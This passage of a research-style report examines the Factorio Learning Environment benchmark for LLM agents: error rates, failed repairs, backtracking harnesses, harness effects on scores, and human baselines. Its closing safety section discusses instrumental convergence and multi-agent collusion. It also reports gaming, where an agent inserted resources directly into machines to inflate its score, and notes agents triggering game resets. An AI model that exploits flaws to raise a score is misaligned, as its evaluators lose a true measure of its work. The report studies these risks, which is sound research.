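The run has no FLE score, because it used different software and had no 5,000-step limit. One success also doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would reach a rocket. FLE's production score depends on what a factory makes and uses up, whether a belt or the character delivers the ingredients. If FLE had scored the run, the ferrying would have lowered the score only by taking up steps and leaving machines idle between deliveries.

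Agents also finished other long games that autumn. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won the notoriously difficult dungeon game on its third attempt, using a harness the model had built itself. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents wrote 2,783 programs over 27 hours to defeat the game's final boss, nearly seven times the roughly 412 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in an open-play run of Factorio. 5,000 steps may be too few to show how large a factory current agents can build.

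## Error recovery, and how far a score reflects the model

Hopkins and colleagues found that 56% of steps ended in an execution error even in the March 2025 lab-play runs where the agent completed its task. The successful agents recovered from their errors, but others often repeated theirs or damaged a working part of the factory while trying to fix something else.

### Error rates

A low error rate did not indicate a good agent. The paper reports what share of each of four models' programs failed, probably in open-play.

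| Model | Programs that failed | Lab-play success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.2% | 5.2% |

GPT-4o mini had the fewest failures and the lowest success rate. An agent that attempts little has few chances to fail, and a program that only prints a message almost always runs without an error. Another table in the paper lists different failure rates, perhaps from other runs. Claude's rate in that table is the highest of the six models, at 50.6%.

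The strongest models of September 2025 failed less often. Factorio Learning Environment's *v0.3.0 SDK Release* gives mean error rates of 23.0% for Claude Opus 4.1, 25.1% for GPT-5, 27.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 40.9% for Grok 4. Over a 64-step run, that is about 15 errors for Opus 4.1 and 26 for Grok 4. GPT-5 recovered well from its errors, while Grok 4 often got stuck trying to fix them. Most models made more errors in the middle of a run, when their factories were more complex.

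The team also sorted the errors by type. Some programs were not valid Python, some misused FLE's functions, and some made what the team calls "pragmatic" errors, where the code is sound but doesn't fit the situation in the game. The agent in the gear-wheel example made a pragmatic error when it tried to lay a belt through a chest. Pragmatic errors made up 97.7% of Opus 4.1's total, and none of its errors came from invalid Python. The team concludes that Opus 4.1 wrote good code but struggled to keep an accurate picture of the game state.

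However, pragmatic errors made up 97.7% of Opus 4.1's errors partly because the model made so few errors of other types. They affected about 22% of its steps. For GPT-5, invalid Python accounted for 21% of errors and misused functions for another 12% to 17%. If the rest were pragmatic, they affected about 16% of its steps. The figures therefore don't show that Opus 4.1 understood its factory less well than the other models did. Opus 4.1 also solved more tasks than GPT-5, and a larger factory has more places where a new belt can run into something.

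### Repairs that failed

In March 2025, Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 could usually correct a simple mistake, such as a wrong call to one of FLE's functions. They had more trouble when a factory produced too little and no error message explained why. Hopkins and colleagues report that agents then checked whether each machine was working, but not whether the machines were connected correctly.

One backward inserter can idle machines far away, so a status such as `NO_INGREDIENTS` often doesn't show the cause. The agent must trace the material back towards the mine to find it, and no function in the paper's list does this automatically. Agents often blamed the wrong part and broke something that worked.

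Some agents stopped looking for other explanations. In one run, GPT-4o made the same faulty call for 78 steps in a row and received the same error message each time. The original harness may have contributed to this, because it showed the model its last 32 steps in full. If these steps were programs, then after 32 failures the detailed record contained only the faulty call.

GPT-4o mini gave up in two runs. In one, after several failed searches, it looked for stone near coordinates (100, 100) and again received an error. It concluded that the map contained no resources and suggested a reset, then requested one 234 more times before the run ended. If each request was a separate program, these requests made up about 6% of the programs the paper counts for GPT-4o mini, and most would have counted as error-free.

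Coding agents in 2026 still put a lot of effort into failed repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 software tasks. The median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much model output as the median successful one, so the failing agents had kept working. Agents that ran a test after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, though this is only a correlation. The equivalent in Factorio would be to measure the whole factory's output after each repair.

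An agent can fail often and still succeed if the environment lets it try again. The four Gemini agents that Faldor and colleagues placed in Minecraft died 605 times, about once every 2.7 minutes, and still defeated the dragon. They shared what they had learned and recovered items that teammates had dropped.

### Backtracking

A program that fails halfway leaves its earlier actions in place. Suppose an agent's program places a boiler and a steam engine, then fails while laying the pipe between them. If the agent corrects the pipe and runs the whole program again, it fails at the first line, because a boiler already stands there. The Factorio Learning Environment team found that agents in this position could spend a long time on repairs without getting closer to their goal. In May 2025 it released a harness with backtracking, which works as follows:

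1. The harness runs the agent's program.
2. If the program raises an error, the harness returns the game to its state before the program started.
3. The model reads the error message and the versions it has already tried, then writes a new one.
4. The cycle repeats until a version runs without an error or the agent reaches the maximum number of attempts.
5. The harness keeps only the changes made by an error-free version, and only successful programs stay in the agent's memory.

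This harness change raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lab-play success rate from 21.9% to 28.1%, almost the level of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the team again used 96 runs, the increase amounts to six more successful runs.

The gain is probably real, though the sample is small. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 75% chance of success on each of its seven solvable tasks, its total would typically vary by about two successes from one set of runs to the next. Six extra successes would be an unusually large change, and two of the tasks it solved were new. Backtracking gives the agent a clean map, a memory without failed programs and several attempts at each program, and it is less clear which of these helped. To separate their effects, researchers could give an ordinary agent the same number of model calls.

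Backtracking also can't detect a mistake that causes no error message. A program that places an inserter backwards runs normally, so the harness keeps the result. Because backtracking, rather than the model, undoes the damage, a score obtained with it is weaker evidence of whether the model can repair a broken factory. The September 2025 tests did not use backtracking.

The map images in the May release, by contrast, brought no clear gain.

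### How much the harness changes a score

In 2026, several groups changed only the harness around a model, mostly in tests of coding or office work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 9.5-point difference for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the gap between harnesses was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for a Qwen model. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows in several languages, found almost no difference for GLM-5.1 but a large one for Claude Opus 4.8. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used the retail tasks of τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer.

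| Test | Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9 | 55.4 |
| *Harness-Bench*, general tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 | 73.1 |
| *PolyWorkBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8 | 92.3 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 40.0 | 66.7 |

Chance can explain part of such a gap. The τ-bench comparison used only 15 tasks, and one combination of model and harness scored 73.3 on one run and 86.7 on an identical rerun. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the harness changed a model's score by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. Token use varied far more, with up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task under one harness as under another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which covers investment-banking work, likewise found that the harness had a modest effect on quality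 and a large one on running time.

Vats and Golev also found that some failures depended on the harness rather than the model. Agents in OpenCode, for example, tended to fall into idle loops and run out of time whichever model they used. The harness may also explain, at least partly, the agents' repeated repairs in FLE. Hopkins and colleagues ran all six models in one harness, so their results can't show whether a weakness came from the models or was encouraged by the harness.

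Rankings may depend less on the harness than scores do. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a test of AI research and development, three models kept the same order under three harness settings. The best result out of three runs changed by at most 0.035 on the test's scale, while the average changed by up to 0.055. If the same holds in FLE, the pass@8 results of September 2025 depend less on the harness than a mean success rate would, but they don't show how reliable an agent is.

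Within each release, FLE tested all models in the same basic harness, except in the backtracking result. This makes the ranking fair in one sense, but *PolyWorkBench* found no harness that was best for every model. FLE's rankings therefore apply to models in that harness, and a lower-ranked model might do better in another.

### The missing human baseline

Hopkins and colleagues outplayed the agents, but they published no scores for people using the Python functions. They argue that the scores still show how the agents compare in planning, spatial reasoning and resource management.

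This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it doesn't explain why the best model in March 2025 succeeded in only 21.9% of runs. If experienced players limited to the same functions and number of calls completed nearly every task, the low score would mostly reflect the agents, but if they completed only half, much of the difficulty would lie in the interface. Relative scores also can't show which ability a weaker model lacks, since it may plan well but misuse FLE's functions.

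The Decoder's *Factorio joins growing list of video games doubling as AI benchmarking tools* reported in 2025 that the Factorio Learning Environment team had proposed adding human benchmarks. The September 2025 release included none, though the team wrote in it that "in human terms, frontier models are shockingly bad at playing Factorio".

Kant gives a rough scale for people who play with mouse and screen. A novice's factory makes up to about 30 science packs a minute, an intermediate player's 30 to 200, and an advanced player's 200 to more than 1,000. Lab-play's quota of 16 packs a minute falls in the novice range. But the scale can't replace a baseline, because players develop a factory over dozens of hours, while a lab-play agent has a short run and a fixed stock of machines. In 2026 Madden reported a rocket launch by an agent using a different library, which shows that an agent can finish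 the game through code.

### System engineering and economically valuable work

Part of the case for FLE's wider importance is Kant's argument that Factorio exercises system engineering, which is the design, construction and management of large systems with many interacting parts. Kant draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's "law of requisite variety", according to which a system stays stable only if it has enough different responses to the disturbances it meets. Keeping those responses available reduces efficiency. For example, a workshop adapts to a new product more easily than a specialised assembly line, but it is slower.

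Kant also uses Stafford Beer's "viable system model", which divides the work of any lasting organisation into five levels. All five have counterparts in Factorio, but FLE tests some of them much better than others.

| Level | Example in Factorio | Place in FLE |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Drills, furnaces and assembling machines | Both settings |
| Coordination | Belts that connect the machines | Both settings |
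| Present management | Balancing supplies and removing bottlenecks | Both settings, but lab-play requires only one successful minute |
| Future planning | Choosing research and opening new mines | Open-play |
| Purpose | Deciding what the factory is for | Fixed by the instruction |

FLE tests adaptation least, since an agent never has to keep an established factory running when demand changes. Kant's proposal included an evaluator that could cut off supplies or cause a power failure, which would test adaptation more directly.

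Kant answers three objections. The first is that system engineering is premature while models still reason unreliably. Kant replies that harder tasks can reveal what is missing. The second is that a misaligned agent could damage a power grid or supply chain. Kant accepts the danger but considers the benefits substantial, and relies on clear requirements, feedback and human validation to control it. The third is that Factorio is unrealistic. Kant replies that it keeps the planning and trade-offs of engineering without the distraction of detailed physics, and that researchers can add tests from particular industries. This last reply is plausible, but Kant reports no experiment showing that skill in Factorio carries over to real engineering.

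The FLE team offers some indirect evidence. It found that its September 2025 ranking resembled the ranking on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work, more closely than the rankings on four exam-style benchmarks.

Four models can finish in only 24 different orders, so a random ranking would match FLE's exactly once in 24 times. With five tests to compare, the chance of at least one exact match is

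1 − (23/24)^5 ≈ 19%

The resemblance could easily be a coincidence, although real rankings aren't random and the gaps also carry some information. A better study would test dozens of models of different ages and sizes on both benchmarks.

A game score may measure something useful even if it is unrelated to scores on other tests. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2025) found that success in Pokémon battles was almost unrelated to scores on standard language-model benchmarks. This suggests that the game tests a separate ability, but doesn't show that the ability matters outside the game.

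### Factoriax

In October 2026, *Factoriax* (Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão, 2026) described an agent that collected achievements without building a working factory. The agent played in a simplified relative of Factorio that runs on a graphics processor. Factorio's normal speed of 60 updates a second is too slow for most reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over millions of games. Factoriax can complete a billion training steps, or about 500,000 games, in eight minutes.

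In its first task, Easy Rocket, the agent has 2,000 moves on a 16-by-16 grid to build a rocket from 100 hulls and 100 engine units, too many parts to make by hand in that time. The researchers trained a small neural network ten times, for 10 billion steps each. It averaged 17.7 of the 25 achievements and stopped improving after about 1.5 billion steps. It learned to gather resources, craft machines and place them on the map, but it never arranged them into even a partly working factory. A script the researchers wrote earned all 25 on each of 16 maps, so the task was possible.

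Beurskens and colleagues attribute the failures to the rewards. No achievement rewarded the agent for connecting its machines in a particular way. Engine units require copper, but the only other machine that uses copper earned no reward. The agent therefore had little reason to collect copper and was unlikely to discover engine units by accident.

The experiment provides little evidence about the spatial reasoning of language models, which start with a good deal of information about Factorio. The network started with no information about factories, could not read a description of its goal, and received the map as a flat list of numbers, with nothing built in to show which tiles were neighbours. But the result does illustrate a problem with counting achievements that also affects FLE's milestones. An agent can collect most of the early ones without connecting anything.

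### Safety research and reward hacking

Hopkins and colleagues proposed using FLE to study instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and power. Researchers could measure how an agent divides its effort between gathering resources, expanding its territory and defending itself.

Open-play is poorly suited to this, because an agent told to build the largest factory possible needs resources for its assigned goal. Researchers would learn more by assigning a small goal, such as making 16 gear wheels a minute, and seeing whether the agent took over far more ore than it needed. To study defence, they would have to turn the hostile wildlife back on.

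*Factorio Learning Environment* also suggested that several agents could share a factory or compete for scarce ore. The May 2025 release made this possible, with private or public messages and separate instructions for each agent. The team wanted to evaluate cooperation, conflict and collusion. The agents took turns to plan and act, which avoided clashes between simultaneous actions, but they still didn't fully account for what the others had done. This caused new errors that were sometimes hard to repair.

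No FLE study of resource acquisition or conflict between agents appears to have been published by December 2026, but researchers have begun similar work in other games. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents that spent three hours in Minecraft trying to build a thriving civilization. They cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds, and later rationed food with a ledger, written rules and permits. The agent listed first in their directory became the leader. Most Minecraft games begin with cutting trees, so without a comparison group pursuing a different goal, the episode is weak evidence of instrumental convergence.

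Hopkins and colleagues saw no direct case of reward hacking in March 2025, though agents occasionally managed to trigger a reset of the game. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task. They warned that they had put little optimisation pressure on the agents. Training a model to maximise its FLE score would reward it for exploiting any flaw it found in the Python functions or in Factorio itself.

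The agent in *Prime Agent* that put resources directly into assembling machines later confirmed this concern. FLE's production score partly protects against this trick, provided the game's statistics don't count the created items as produced. Two plates created this way would still count as consumed when a machine turned them into a gear wheel, so the agent would gain 1.08 points instead of 12.18. It could still gain many points by making an item worth much more than its ingredients.
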